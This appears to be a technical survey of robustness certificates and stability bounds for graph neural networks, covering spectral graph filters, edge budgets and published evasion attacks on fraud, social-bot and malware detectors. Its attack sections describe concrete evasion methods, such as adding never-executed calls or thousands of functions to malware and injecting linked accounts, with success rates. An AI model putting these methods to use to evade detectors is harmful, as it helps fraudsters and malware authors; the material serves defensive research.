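# Robustness guarantees for graph neural networks under adversarial edge perturbation

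## Graph detectors, graph filters and the meaning of a guarantee

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, the edges that join them, and some values on each node. People use such models to flag fraudulent accounts, social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) and malicious software. In these cases the evidence often lies more in the connections, such as who deals with whom or which parts of a program call which others, than in any single record. This reliance on connections is also a weakness, because whoever runs an account can usually add or remove some of its links, and each change alters the model's input. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) points out that on the web, where graph models are widely used, adversaries are common and attacks are easy to carry out.

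A robustness guarantee is a proof about this situation. Ideally, it would show that a detector still flags a particular account no matter which five links the account's owner adds or deletes. Two kinds of existing results are relevant. Signal processing has produced stability theorems, which limit how much a network's output can change when its graph changes slightly. Research on attacks against machine learning has produced certificates, each of which covers a single prediction. It is not obvious that a stability theorem can substitute for a certificate when someone is choosing the links deliberately.

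### How a detector scores an account or a program

Every node starts with a vector of features, such as an account's age and posting rate, or counts of the instructions in a program's function. The network then updates these vectors in rounds, each time combining every node's vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, names two properties that distinguish this procedure from an ordinary neural network. The summary does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and all nodes share one update rule, so a trained model runs on graphs of any size. After k rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within k edges of it. An account's score can therefore depend on a link between two accounts it isn't directly connected to, if they are close enough.

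To score an account, the network turns that account's final vector into either a single number or one number per class (a logit), in which case it predicts the class with the largest logit. To score a program, an analyst can build its call graph, in which the nodes are functions and an edge means that one function calls another. The network runs the same rounds on this graph, then a readout step merges all the node vectors into one, for instance by summing or averaging them, and a final classifier scores the result.

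Here is a detector small enough to check by hand. Suppose an earlier stage has looked at each account's profile and given account v the value x_v = +1 if it seems suspicious and −1 if it seems honest. Write d_v for the degree of v, the number of links it has. The score of an account t is then a sum over its neighbours v:

score(t) = Σ x_v / √(d_t d_v)

The detector flags t when its score is positive. Suppose t has two neighbours, both suspicious, each with 10 links. Each neighbour adds 1/√20, or about 0.224, to the score. The total is 2/√20, or about 0.447, so the detector flags t.

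Account t's own value x_t is not used in this calculation. A neighbour with many links counts for less. A suspicious neighbour with 1,000 links would contribute about 0.022, a tenth as much, which seems reasonable because being one of a thousand contacts is weak evidence. But because the degrees are in the denominator, a new link at t raises d_t and shrinks the existing terms. A new link between t's neighbour v and a third account raises d_v, which changes t's score even though t's own links are the same.

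The two stages resemble those of PPNP, a model Bojchevski and Günnemann work with. A neural network first computes logits for each node from that node's features alone, and then a matrix built from the graph spreads those logits between nodes.

### The graph as a matrix and as a filter

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with n nodes is an n × n matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Other common encodings are the Laplacian, D − A, and the normalised forms D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) and I − D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees and I is the identity matrix. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) uses the term graph shift operator for all of these, meaning any matrix S whose entry for two different nodes is zero unless an edge joins them. The paper also assumes that S is symmetric, which suits undirected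 edges.

If x is the vector of node values, Sx replaces each node's value with a weighted sum of its neighbours' values (plus a multiple of its own value, if S has a nonzero diagonal). Multiplying by S again brings in values from nodes two steps away. The toy detector uses S = D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), and the vector Sx holds the scores of all accounts.

A graph filter combines several such steps:

H(S) = h₀ I + h₁ S + h₂ S² + … + h_K S^K

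The tutorial *Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro, 2020) describes this as passing information along edges, with the order K setting how far it travels. The model learns the coefficients h_k in training, while S comes from the graph. An attacker who edits edges after training changes S but not the coefficients.

To see what such a change does, it helps to break x into patterns that S handles simply. An eigenvector of S is a pattern of values over the nodes that S merely rescales, and the factor of rescaling is its eigenvalue λ. A symmetric S has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any x is a sum of them in suitable amounts. Applying S^k multiplies each pattern's amount by λ^k. Applying the whole filter multiplies it by

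h(λ) = h₀ + h₁ λ + h₂ λ² + … + h_K λ^K

This scalar function h is the frequency response, which gives the filter's gain at each eigenvalue. Gama and colleagues stress that h depends only on the filter's coefficients. The graph's eigenvalues determine where h is evaluated, and its eigenvectors determine the signal components that the resulting gains multiply. Editing an edge therefore does not change h, but it shifts the eigenvalues and rotates the eigenvectors. Where h is steep, a small shift in an eigenvalue changes the gain substantially. Stability theorems start from these effects.

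The smallest useful case has two accounts and one link. Then S has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1, where the linked accounts agree, and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue −1, where they disagree. Frequency on a graph measures this disagreement. *Identifying First-order Lowpass Graph Signals using Perron Frobenius Theorem* (2021) uses the quantity xᵀLx, where L is the Laplacian. On an unweighted graph, this is the sum of squared differences across all edges, and it is small for a low-frequency signal x. The same paper warns that low frequencies correspond to small eigenvalues of the Laplacian but large eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. S behaves like the adjacency matrix in this respect. A theorem that restricts a filter "at large eigenvalues" therefore restricts its high frequencies if the matrix is the Laplacian and its low frequencies if it is the adjacency matrix.

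A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens the rest, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. *A User Guide to Low-Pass Graph Signal Processing and its Applications* (2020) defines low-pass filters by a cut-off frequency and a low-pass ratio, which is the largest absolute gain above the cut-off divided by the smallest absolute gain at or below it. The filter is low-pass if this ratio is below 1, and stronger the closer the ratio is to 0.

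With the toy operator S, the filter (I + S)/2 has the response (1 + λ)/2, which is 1 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = −1, so it is low-pass; (I − S)/2 is high-pass. If the two linked accounts have the values +1 and +1, the low-pass filter returns them unchanged, and if they have +1 and −1, it returns zeros. The high-pass filter does the reverse. A low-pass detector therefore treats linked accounts as alike, while a high-pass detector picks out an account that differs from its contacts. The better choice for a given fraud problem depends on whom the fraudsters link to, which varies between real detection graphs.

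The toy detector has h(λ) = λ. Its gain is 1 at λ = 1, 0 at λ = 0 and −1 at λ = −1, so the sharpest disagreement passes at full strength with its sign reversed. The detector is therefore not strictly low-pass on a graph with eigenvalues near −1. PPNP comes closer to the ideal. Its matrix is (1 − α)(I − αS)^(-1), where S is the same as in the toy detector and α is a constant between 0 and 1. This amounts to a polynomial with infinitely many, steadily shrinking terms. PPNP's response is (1 − α)/(1 − αλ). For α = 0.85, the gain falls from 1 at λ = 1 to 0.15 at λ = 0 and about 0.08 at λ = −1.

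### From filters to layers

A layer of a graph neural network wraps a filter in two further operations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, write layer l as

X_l = σ( g(S) X_(l−1) Θ_l )

where X_(l−1) holds the incoming features, one row per node and one column per feature. The filter g(S) moves information between nodes. The weight matrix Θ_l, which training sets, mixes the features within each node. The nonlinearity σ then acts on every entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The toy detector is a single layer with filter S, weight 1 and no nonlinearity.

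Without the nonlinearity σ, a stack of layers with one feature each would collapse into a single longer filter, and its frequency response would describe the network completely. The nonlinearity prevents this by spreading energy from one frequency to others. Gama and colleagues use a separate filter for every pair of incoming and outgoing features, so a layer with F features on each side has F² filters. Extending a result about filters to such a network therefore requires accounting for the number of filters in each layer as well as the network's depth.

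The widely used graph convolutional network has this form, with a filter that reaches one step along the graph's edges per layer. Ruiz and colleagues class graph attention networks, which compute a weight for each edge from the data, as a different architecture. A theorem about graph filters therefore does not automatically apply to a fraud detector that uses attention.

### Evasion, poisoning and the edge budget

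*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for example by inserting or altering training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the input to a model that has already been trained. Zhang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for graphs. They study how a trained network, with its filter and weights fixed, responds to a change in the graph, and they treat the effect of altered training data as a separate subject. Their example of a change in the graph is a set of bot accounts that add and drop connections to mislead a fake-news detector.

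Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate on graphs than on images, because the accounts a detector is trained on and the accounts it classifies often belong to the same network. A purchased link that appears after training is evasion, but it becomes training data the next time the operator refits the model. A guarantee against evasion holds for one set of trained weights and no longer applies once the operator replaces them.

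Any guarantee also needs a limit on the attacker, since an attacker who could rewrite the whole graph could produce any score the model can give. The usual limit is an edge budget B, the largest number of edge edits (additions or deletions of one edge) that the attacker can make. Bojchevski and Günnemann use a more flexible limit, in which the attacker can add or delete only edges designated as "fragile" and all other edges are fixed. A global budget caps the total number of edits, and a local budget caps the edits at each node. Choosing which edges are fragile can also rule out all deletions or all additions.

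Even a tiny budget allows a great many graphs. Among 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 possible links, so one edit can produce 499,500 different graphs, and two edits can produce about 125 billion. Running the detector on each graph in turn is therefore infeasible for budgets of more than a few edits.

### Margin, certificate and stability bound

The margin of a verdict is the distance between its score and the score at which the verdict would change. For account t the margin is 0.447, because the threshold is zero. With several classes, Bojchevski and Günnemann subtract each rival class's logit from the logit of the given class and use the smallest difference.

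A certificate is a proof that one verdict is the same for every graph within the budget. For account t and budget B it has this form:

for every graph G′ that differs from G by at most B edge edits, score of t in G′ > 0

Equivalently, the worst-case margin, meaning the smallest score of t over all those graphs, is positive. Because the guarantee covers every such graph, it holds regardless of how the attacker searches, how much computing power the attacker has or what the attacker knows about the model. It does not show that the classification is correct. If t is an honest account connected to dishonest ones and the model wrongly flags it, a certificate proves only that the wrong label stays the same on all those graphs.

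Developers often can show only that a detector kept its verdicts under the attacks they tried, which is weaker than a certificate. However many attacks fail, this evidence covers only the graphs those attacks produced. A single successful attack is enough to refute a certificate for the same budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann describe a cat-and-mouse game in which a new attack sooner or later breaks each heuristic defence. Six years later, Vassilev and colleagues report the same pattern in machine learning in general, with defences that looked good against weak attackers failing against stronger ones.

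A stability bound is, like a certificate, a statement about every graph in some set, but its subject is different. It has the form "the output changes by at most β for every graph whose shift operator lies within a given distance of the original". Gama and colleagues, who proved bounds of this kind, had in mind errors in estimating a graph and graphs that drift over time, and they expressly left crafted attacks aside. That does not make a bound useless against an attacker, since a worst case over all small changes includes the malicious ones. (Zhang and colleagues instead study the expected change, averaged over random node data. An average of that sort cannot certify a particular account, whose data are whatever they are.)

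A bound on the change in t's score certifies the verdict only when the bound is smaller than the margin, here 0.447. If no graph within the budget can move the score by more than β, the score is at least 0.447 − β on all of them. With β = 0.3, the score never falls below 0.147, so t stays flagged. With β = 0.6, the lower limit is −0.153, so the bound is still true but does not show whether the verdict can change.

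If a vector of logits can move by a distance β, the leading logit can fall by β/√2 while a rival rises by β/√2. The gap between them then shrinks by √2 β, so a guarantee requires a margin larger than that. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this condition for classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant, which is a cap on the ratio of output change to input change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) adds that a better certificate has to use more information about the model than its Lipschitz constant, because some function with that constant loses its margin exactly at the limit.

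The margin and the Lipschitz constant both matter, and either is easy to misread alone. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz constants, notes that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than these networks and still lose it within a far shorter distance, so a confident score alone is not evidence of robustness. A network with a small Lipschitz constant that is trained without regard to the margin yields certificates that are correct but cover almost no change to the input.

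A failed certificate usually doesn't show whether an attack exists. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) says this of certificates on graphs, where a budget outside the proven range may or may not allow an attack. Exact methods are the exception, because they find the true worst-case margin instead of a lower bound on it. Bojchevski and Günnemann have such a method for their model when the budget is purely local. If the worst-case margin is negative, their method also gives a specific graph that changes the prediction.

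## What an attacker can change in fraud, bot and malware graphs

A plain edge budget treats every addition and deletion alike, but real attackers can make only some of these changes. A bot can follow a celebrity but cannot make the celebrity follow back, and a malware author can add calls to a program but must keep the ones its malicious behavior depends on. A guarantee that ignores these constraints may cover graphs that no attacker could produce, which makes it harder to prove than necessary. Worse, it may omit common changes, such as opening new accounts, in which case a valid certificate gives no protection against them.

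### Fraud: new nodes that bring their own links

What a node represents depends on the kind of fraud. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) attack detectors on three graphs. In YelpChi, each node is a review. In LifeIns, which comes from an anonymous insurance company, nodes are claims and edges are relationships that domain experts defined. In GossipCop-S, nodes are news articles, and an edge joins two articles when several users tweeted both. A payment network would more naturally have accounts as nodes and transfers as edges.

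In GossipCop-S, edges between articles are derived from user activity, so an attacker can change them only indirectly, and the number of edges gained per action varies. If a group of fake accounts tweets the same ten articles, every pair of those articles could gain an edge, for a total of 45. But the dataset keeps only the edges in the top 5% by engagement (plus enough others to keep the graph connected), so a few tweets may produce no edge at all. Setting a realistic edge budget for such a graph requires estimating how many tweets, reviews or claims an attacker can produce, then working out how many edges the graph's construction rule would create from them.

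The effort an attack takes also differs between the three cases. On a review site, fraudsters can post many fake reviews under different IDs, and on social media they can run many fake accounts. In medical insurance, they may need a doctor or an insurance agent to supply a false diagnosis, so they can presumably create far fewer fakes. Attackers mostly cannot change existing links. Choi and colleagues point out that doing so takes privileged access to the platform, and a sender cannot remove a completed transfer from the bank's ledger.

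The attack they study is therefore node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes, can choose their features, and connects them to each other or to existing nodes. The attacker cannot delete anything or add an edge between two existing nodes. One cap limits the number of new nodes and another limits the total number of new edges, which the attacker can divide unevenly among the new nodes.

On YelpChi these caps average about 25 new nodes and 2,120 new edges per gang. The edge cap is only 0.055% of the graph's edges, but it is large for an average gang, which has about five reviews. Those five reviews can have at most 125 links to the 25 new nodes, and the new nodes can have at most 300 links among themselves. The remaining 1,700 or so edges would have to connect the new nodes to nearby reviews that belong to bystanders. Each gang member gains at most 25 links, which is modest given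 that the average review on YelpChi has 168. A guarantee that allowed all 2,120 edits at a single review would have to withstand a much stronger attack on that review.

The targets were detectors designed for fraud, which filter or group a node's neighbours because fraudsters hide among honest ones. The attacker could not see inside them and prepared the attack on a plain graph convolutional network instead. The study reports the share of gang members that each detector misclassified as benign, before and after the attack:

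| Detector | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

PC-GNN missed 59% of the gang members on YelpChi before any attack, and a robustness certificate for those reviews would show that their wrong classification is stable.

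When the attacker prepared the attack on the plain network, GAGA's misclassified share on YelpChi rose by less than two percentage points, but when the attacker used a GAGA model instead, it rose to 37.7%. For CARE-GNN, the attack prepared on the plain network was stronger, giving a misclassified share of 55.6%, against 31.9% when prepared on a CARE-GNN model. Better knowledge of the target therefore did not reliably make the attack stronger, and each figure is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve within the same caps.

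Large gangs did the most damage. On GossipCop-S, the attack raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate from 55.0% to 98.7% when a gang and its direct neighbours together numbered more than 1,000 nodes, and from 48.0% to 58.7% when they numbered ten or fewer. Some of this difference comes from the budget rule, because the cap on new nodes grows with the size of the neighbourhood, from one node for a neighbourhood of ten or fewer up to a fixed limit.

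Choi and colleagues left out BWGNN and SplitGNN, two fraud detectors built on spectral graph filters, arguing that such filters rely on the Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors and have trouble with nodes that arrive after training. This omission matters for stability theorems because these detectors are the closest to the filters that the theorems describe, and the study does not show whether they resist the attack. However, a filter in polynomial form needs no eigenvectors at run time, so an operator can apply it to the enlarged graph. A platform that gains new accounts every day has to run its detector on a growing graph anyway.

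### Social bots: cheap follows, expensive followers

In a bot graph, the nodes are accounts and the edges record who follows whom. An attacker can add or delete follows sent from its own accounts. It cannot create follows from genuine users at will, but it can ask for them, buy them, or run more accounts that supply follows instead. It cannot change edges between two accounts unrelated to the attacker.

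*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack close to the smallest possible node injection. To hide one bot, the attacker may only add one new account and connect it by one edge to the target bot or one of its direct neighbours. The edge is a follow, because that is easier to establish. The new account has no followers, so the attacker doesn't need to buy any, and it has at most 100 active days, compared with an average of 2,128 in the TwiBot-22 dataset. The detector must also classify the new account as human, since hiding one bot by exposing another would gain little.

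The target bot passed as human in 74% to 94% of cases against four graph neural networks on TwiBot-22, and in 95% to 96% of cases on the older Cresci-2015 dataset. The detectors flagged the new account in at most 13% of cases on TwiBot-22 and almost never on Cresci-2015. These are evasion attacks in which the attacker does not know the detector's structure or weights.

Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the detector classifies the target as human after the edit, but they do not compare this with the share of bots the detector had already missed. If a detector had missed a third of the bots beforehand, part of the success rate would occur without any attack. The success rates therefore measure the share of bots that went undetected after the edit, which may exceed the share whose verdicts were changed by one edge.

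That a single edge can overturn a verdict is easy to confirm on the toy detector. Account t has two suspicious neighbours with 10 links each and a score of 0.447. Suppose t gains a link to an established, honest-looking account that then also has 10 links. The degree of t rises to 3 and the score becomes 2/√30 − 1/√30, or about 0.183, so the detector still flags t. Now suppose the link comes from a brand-new account that looks honest and has no other links. Its degree is 1, and the score becomes

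2/√30 − 1/√3 ≈ 0.365 − 0.577 = −0.212

The normalisation that reduces the influence of popular accounts gives a new account with a single link more weight than an established neighbour, so injecting one node changes the classification when one edit among existing accounts could not. A real detector has trained weights and usually more layers, so the arithmetic does not carry over directly, but a small attack budget does not in itself guarantee safety.

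The direction of the follow also matters. The new account can follow the target without the target's agreement. Information still flows from the new account to the target, because the model that Wang and colleagues trained to prepare the attack gathers it both from the accounts a user follows and from the user's followers. If a detector does this, strangers can alter an account's score by following it. For example, a crowd of obvious bots could follow an honest user to make the account look bad. A detector that gathered information only from the accounts a user follows would prevent this, but it would lose any evidence in the list of followers. Its shift operator would also be asymmetric, whereas the stability theorem of Gama and colleagues assumes symmetry.

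### How large these graphs are

The table shows the versions of the fraud graphs that Choi and colleagues used and the versions of the bot graphs that Wang and colleagues used. Average degree here is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

| Graph | A node is | Nodes | Edges | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | a news article | 16,488 | 3,865,058 | 469 |
| YelpChi | a review | 45,900 | 3,846,910 | 168 |
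| LifeIns | an insurance claim | 122,792 | 912,833 | 15 |
| TwiBot-22, five subgraphs | an account | 49,140 to 50,809 each | 950,365 to 993,930 each | 38 to 40 |

The complete TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, 139,943 of them bots, and 170,185,937 edges. If all those edges joined accounts, the average degree would be about 340, nearly nine times that of the subgraphs. However, the dataset also contains 86.8 million tweets, and the total probably includes edges between accounts and tweets. Cresci-2015 has even more edges per account, with 7.1 million edges for 5,301 accounts, and it also contains 2.8 million tweets. Researchers should check what a bot dataset's edges connect before deriving a budget from its published edge count.

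The fraud graphs are much denser than the ones on which researchers usually test attacks. Choi and colleagues compare theirs with PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes and 44,338 edges and the largest graph in the work they build on. PubMed's average degree is about 4.5, so five deletions can remove every link of a typical node. On YelpChi, five deletions remove 3% of an average review's links, which makes the same budget a much milder test, at least for edits to the target's own links. Degrees vary widely around these averages, however, and a fraudster with three links is as exposed on YelpChi as anywhere.

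### Malware: calls are easy to add and hard to remove

In malware detection, the attacker writes the program from which the analyst extracts the graph, so the attacker can change any edge as long as the program still runs and does the same harm. Besides the call graph of the program's functions, some detectors use the control-flow graph of each function, where the nodes are blocks of instructions that run in sequence and the edges are the possible jumps between blocks.

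Detectors differ in how finely they divide a program. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, distinguish four levels, where a node stands for a function, a class, a package or a family of packages. MaMaDroid, one of the Android detectors they attack, works with 340 packages or 11 families. At those levels the node set is fixed, and an extra call often changes the weight of an existing edge instead of adding a new one.

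MaMaDroid turns the calls leaving each node into probabilities that sum to 1. If a family makes ten calls, four of them to a suspicious destination, the edge to that destination has a weight of 0.4. An attacker who adds ten calls to harmless destinations halves that weight to 0.2 without deleting anything. The toy detector's normalised matrix behaves in much the same way, so forbidding deletions does not keep the existing entries of the shift operator fixed.

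Whether an attacker can delete edges depends on how far they will go in rewriting the program. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot remove nodes or edges, because removing a call may break the malware, and their attack, BagAmmo, only adds calls. *Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents HRAT, an attack that inserts functions, deletes functions, adds calls and rewires them. A certificate that covers only additions would therefore not cover HRAT. The two positions are compatible because an attacker usually cannot drop a call that does necessary work, but can often rearrange the functions that do that work, which removes some of the old edges from the graph. In tests on more than 30,000 apps, Zhao and colleagues report success in over 90% of cases when they changed the graph data directly, and up to 100% in most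 cases when they changed working apps. They also found that combining several kinds of edit made the attack more effective and more efficient.

Attackers are also limited in which edges they can add. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) permits new calls only from an app's own functions to leaf nodes, meaning Android functions that call nothing further in the graph. In an app with 2,000 functions of its own and 500 such leaves, this allows a million possible calls out of about 6.2 million ordered pairs. The paper argues that these calls don't change the app's behaviour, but a system function can have effects of its own even if it calls nothing else. BagAmmo avoids this problem by adding only calls that never execute. Li and colleagues ran 50 apps before and after modification and saw no difference in behaviour. *MASKDROID* (2024), which proposes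 a more robust Android detector, also tests it only with added edges that leave an app's functions unaffected.

BagAmmo succeeded in 99.9% of cases on average across 32 target models, two of which used a graph convolutional network. The attacker saw only the final verdict, benign or malicious, and needed an average of 7 to 19 rounds of queries, depending on the model. The attack had no fixed budget, and the edges it added came to between 1.2% and 20.5% of the graph's edges. It fooled both graph convolutional networks every time, but needed proportionally more added edges for them (20.5% and 10.4%) than for most of the other targets.

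*PhantomCall* (2026), the most recent of these studies, attacks Windows malware detectors. The attacker can add new functions and calls to them, and can query the detector and see its score. One target, MalGraph, uses control-flow graphs and the call graph, while the other, SAFE+GNN, uses only the call graph, with a summary of each function's code. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged either 0.1% or 1% of benign programs. The strongest version of the attack evaded MalGraph in 97% of cases at both settings, and SAFE+GNN in 97% and 85% respectively. Between 86% and 97% of the evasive programs still showed their malicious behaviour in a sandbox, so the share of usable malware is somewhat lower than the evasion rates.

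The attack used a much larger budget against SAFE+GNN than against MalGraph. For MalGraph, it added one to three functions at each place it changed in the program, and the median program needed only one such place. For SAFE+GNN, it added 2,500 to 3,500 functions per place, and the median program needed changes in two or four places, depending on the threshold. When the attack added only one to three functions per place, its success rate against SAFE+GNN at the 1% setting fell to 3.8%.

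*PhantomCall* attributes this to SAFE+GNN's readout, which averages over all functions. If a program has n functions and the attacker adds m more, the average moves a fraction m/(n + m) of the way from the old functions' mean towards the new functions' mean. For a program with 1,000 functions, three additions move it 0.3% of the way and 3,000 additions move it 75%. Averaging therefore resists small budgets but not large ones. Nothing obvious prevents an attacker from adding many functions to a program, since the additions made the median file only 5.0% or 16.5% bigger.

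Most of the attack's success against MalGraph, where the budget was low, did not depend on new nodes or edges in the call graph. A comparable version of the attack that kept the other changes to the program but added no functions still evaded MalGraph in 89% and 84% of cases, compared with 96% and 94% with the added functions. A certificate that counted only edits to the call graph would therefore miss most of what defeated MalGraph, however large its budget. Against SAFE+GNN, the version without added functions succeeded in only 0.9% and 0.1% of cases, so the attack's success there depended on the new functions.

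The attack succeeded on 84.5% to 100% of the programs that a detector had rated at least 95% likely to be malware. This range also includes results for MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes.

A defender can try to impose a budget on the attacker by rejecting programs with unusual graphs. The structural checks in *PhantomCall* caught every evasive program but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of benign ones. A small change in how the new functions connect weakened the check with the fewest false alarms. Retraining the detectors on evasive examples reduced the attack's success rate to between 26% and 83%. Neither measure gives an operator a reliable budget B to use in a certificate.

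### From permitted edits to a budget

Bojchevski and Günnemann's "fragile" edges can express many of these restrictions. For a bot, the fragile edges are the follows that accounts under the attacker's control can send or withdraw. For an Android app under the additions-only rule, they are the missing calls from the app's own functions to the leaves. Narrowing the set this way reduces the number of graphs a certificate must cover and, if the rule is right, excludes none that the attacker could produce. Such a rule can be wrong, as Zhao and colleagues' deletions show.

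Edge-perturbation guarantees are harder to apply when an attacker adds nodes. An extra account makes the graph's shift operator a larger matrix, so the old operator can't be subtracted directly from the new one. A defender can avoid this problem by including unlinked nodes in the original graph that an attacker might later activate. Opening an account then counts as adding edges to one of these reserved nodes, and the node set stays formally fixed.

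But the attacker also chooses the new node's features. If the reserved node in the toy example has the value +1, a link to it leaves t flagged and certification might well succeed, but if the value is −1, the same link removes the flag. The bot study suggests that choosing the features matters more than choosing the link. When Wang and colleagues attached the new account to a random node in the target's immediate neighbourhood, success rates against the four detectors stayed within about three percentage points of those for the optimised attack. To cover this attack, a guarantee against edge edits would have to hold for every set of features a new account could plausibly have, not just for fixed features.

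It also matters whether the budget is a total or applies per node. On YelpChi, the total is thousands of edits, but at most a few dozen are at any one gang member. A malware detector classifies a program's whole graph, so a per-node cap alone does little to limit the attack. Adding one call from each of 3,000 functions stays within a cap of one but still adds 3,000 edges.

One follow is about 0.0001% of the edges in a TwiBot-22 subgraph. The calls added to Android apps averaged up to 20.5% of the graph's edges, depending on the detector. The share can be higher for Windows programs, since adding 2,500 calls to a program that had 5,000 is a 50% increase. These percentages are a poor guide to how far the shift operator moves, which depends on where the edits fall and how the matrix is normalised.

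All of the attacks are evasion attacks. Choi and colleagues consider poisoning too resource-intensive for the attacker because the training data is so large. However, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier poisoning attack on bot detection that changed the labels of bots in the training set and added copies of existing accounts.

| | Fraud gang | Social bot | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | Edges with at least one new node as an endpoint | Follows from accounts the attacker runs; one in the study by Wang and colleagues | Calls, and in some attacks new functions |
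| Deletions | None | None in the study; in practice the attacker's own follows | None in BagAmmo; functions and rewired calls in HRAT |
| Node set | Growing | Growing by one account | Growing at function level; fixed at package or family level |
| Budget | Total per gang, for nodes and for edges | Total of one node and one edge | Total per program; BagAmmo used 1.2% to 20.5% of edges |
| Stage | Evasion | Evasion | Evasion |

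## How large an edge edit is when measured as a matrix

The stability theorems for graph filters are stated in terms of the size of the matrix E = Ŝ − S, where S and Ŝ are the shift operators before and after the attack. To apply them when an attacker can make at most B edge edits, a defender has to work out how large E can get, which depends on where the edits fall and on which matrix encodes the graph.

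The theorems measure E by its operator norm ‖E‖, the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. For a symmetric matrix, this is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easier to compute and never smaller than ‖E‖.

### Why the edge count is not enough

In an unweighted, undirected graph, adding an edge between u and v changes the adjacency matrix by a matrix E with 1 at (u, v) and (v, u) and 0 elsewhere. Deleting the edge puts −1 in those two positions instead. Multiplying a vector by E swaps its entries at u and v, flips their signs if the edge was deleted, and sets all other entries to zero. This never lengthens the vector, and it preserves the length if the other entries were already zero, so a single edge edit has spectral norm 1.

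If the attacker makes k edits that all involve the same node, the norm of E is √k. Multiplying E by the vector that is 1 at that node and 0 elsewhere gives k entries of ±1, a vector of length √k, and no other vector of length 1 gives a longer result. If the k edits share no node, E swaps k separate pairs of values and the norm is still 1, however large k is.

The spectral norm of 1,000 edits is 1 if they form a matching (2,000 accounts with one edit each) and 31.6 if they form a star around one account. A dense cluster can have a still larger norm. Linking 45 accounts completely to one another takes 990 additions and has norm 44. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (Gany, Landrier and colleagues, 2026) shows that B edits always have a Frobenius norm of √(2B), which is 44.7 for B = 1,000. The spectral norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm, so 44 is close to the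 maximum. A defender who knows only the total budget can't safely assume a norm much below 44.7.

| Added links | Norm of the change in A | Norm of the change in D − A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 links, no shared node | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 links at one node | 31.6 | 1,001 |
| 990 links among 45 nodes | 44 | 45 |

The star changes the Laplacian D − A much more, because the diagonal contains the node degrees and the central account's degree changes by 1,000. *Generalized Linear Graph Representation* (2026) bounds the largest degree change by √N‖E‖, where N is the number of nodes and E is the change in the adjacency matrix, and notes that the true value is often much smaller when edits are localised in a sparse graph. For the matching in a graph of 100,000 accounts, the bound is 316 and the true value is 1.

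A per-node budget is more informative than a total. If no node has more than b edits, the norm of the adjacency change is at most b, whatever the total, and if some node has exactly b, the norm is at least √b. The cap has to apply at both ends of each edge. For example, a malware author who adds one call from each of 3,000 functions makes a change of norm 1 if every call goes to a different function, but 54.8 if they all go to the same one.

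Measurements on real graphs show the same dependence on placement. Gany and colleagues deleted 10% of the edges of Cora, a citation network whose busiest node has 168 links, in four ways:

| Edges deleted | Norm of the adjacency change |
|---|---|
| Chosen by PR-BCD, an attack on the classifier | 3.77 |
| Random | 4.23 |
| On many shortest paths | 7.50 |
| In the densely connected core | 9.20 |

Cora has roughly 5,300 edges, so deleting a tenth of them gives a ceiling √(2B) of about 33, well above all four results. Most of the norm under random deletion probably comes from the node with the most edges. It has 168, and deleting a tenth of them is a star of about 17 edits, with norm 4.1. For edges on many shortest paths, increasing the share deleted from a tenth to half raised the norm only from 7.50 to 12.92.

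The attack designed to harm the classifier produced the smallest matrix change of the four. A small norm therefore doesn't imply a harmless edit, and an attacker has no particular reason to make the norm large. The norm matters to the defender because the theorems must cover the worst case at a given norm.

### The row sum for a normalised matrix

The toy detector uses S = D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), in which an edit also changes entries for unedited links. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) uses the normalised Laplacian I − S. An edit changes S and I − S by equal and opposite amounts, so the norm of the change is the same for both.

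They start from the fact that the operator norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum, meaning the largest total of absolute values in any row. Let d_u be the degree of u before the attack and d′_u its degree afterwards. The row of E for node u then has the sum

‖E_u‖₁ = Σ_deleted 1/√(d_u d_v) + Σ_added 1/√(d′_u d′_v) + Σ_kept |1/√(d_u d_v) − 1/√(d′_u d′_v)|

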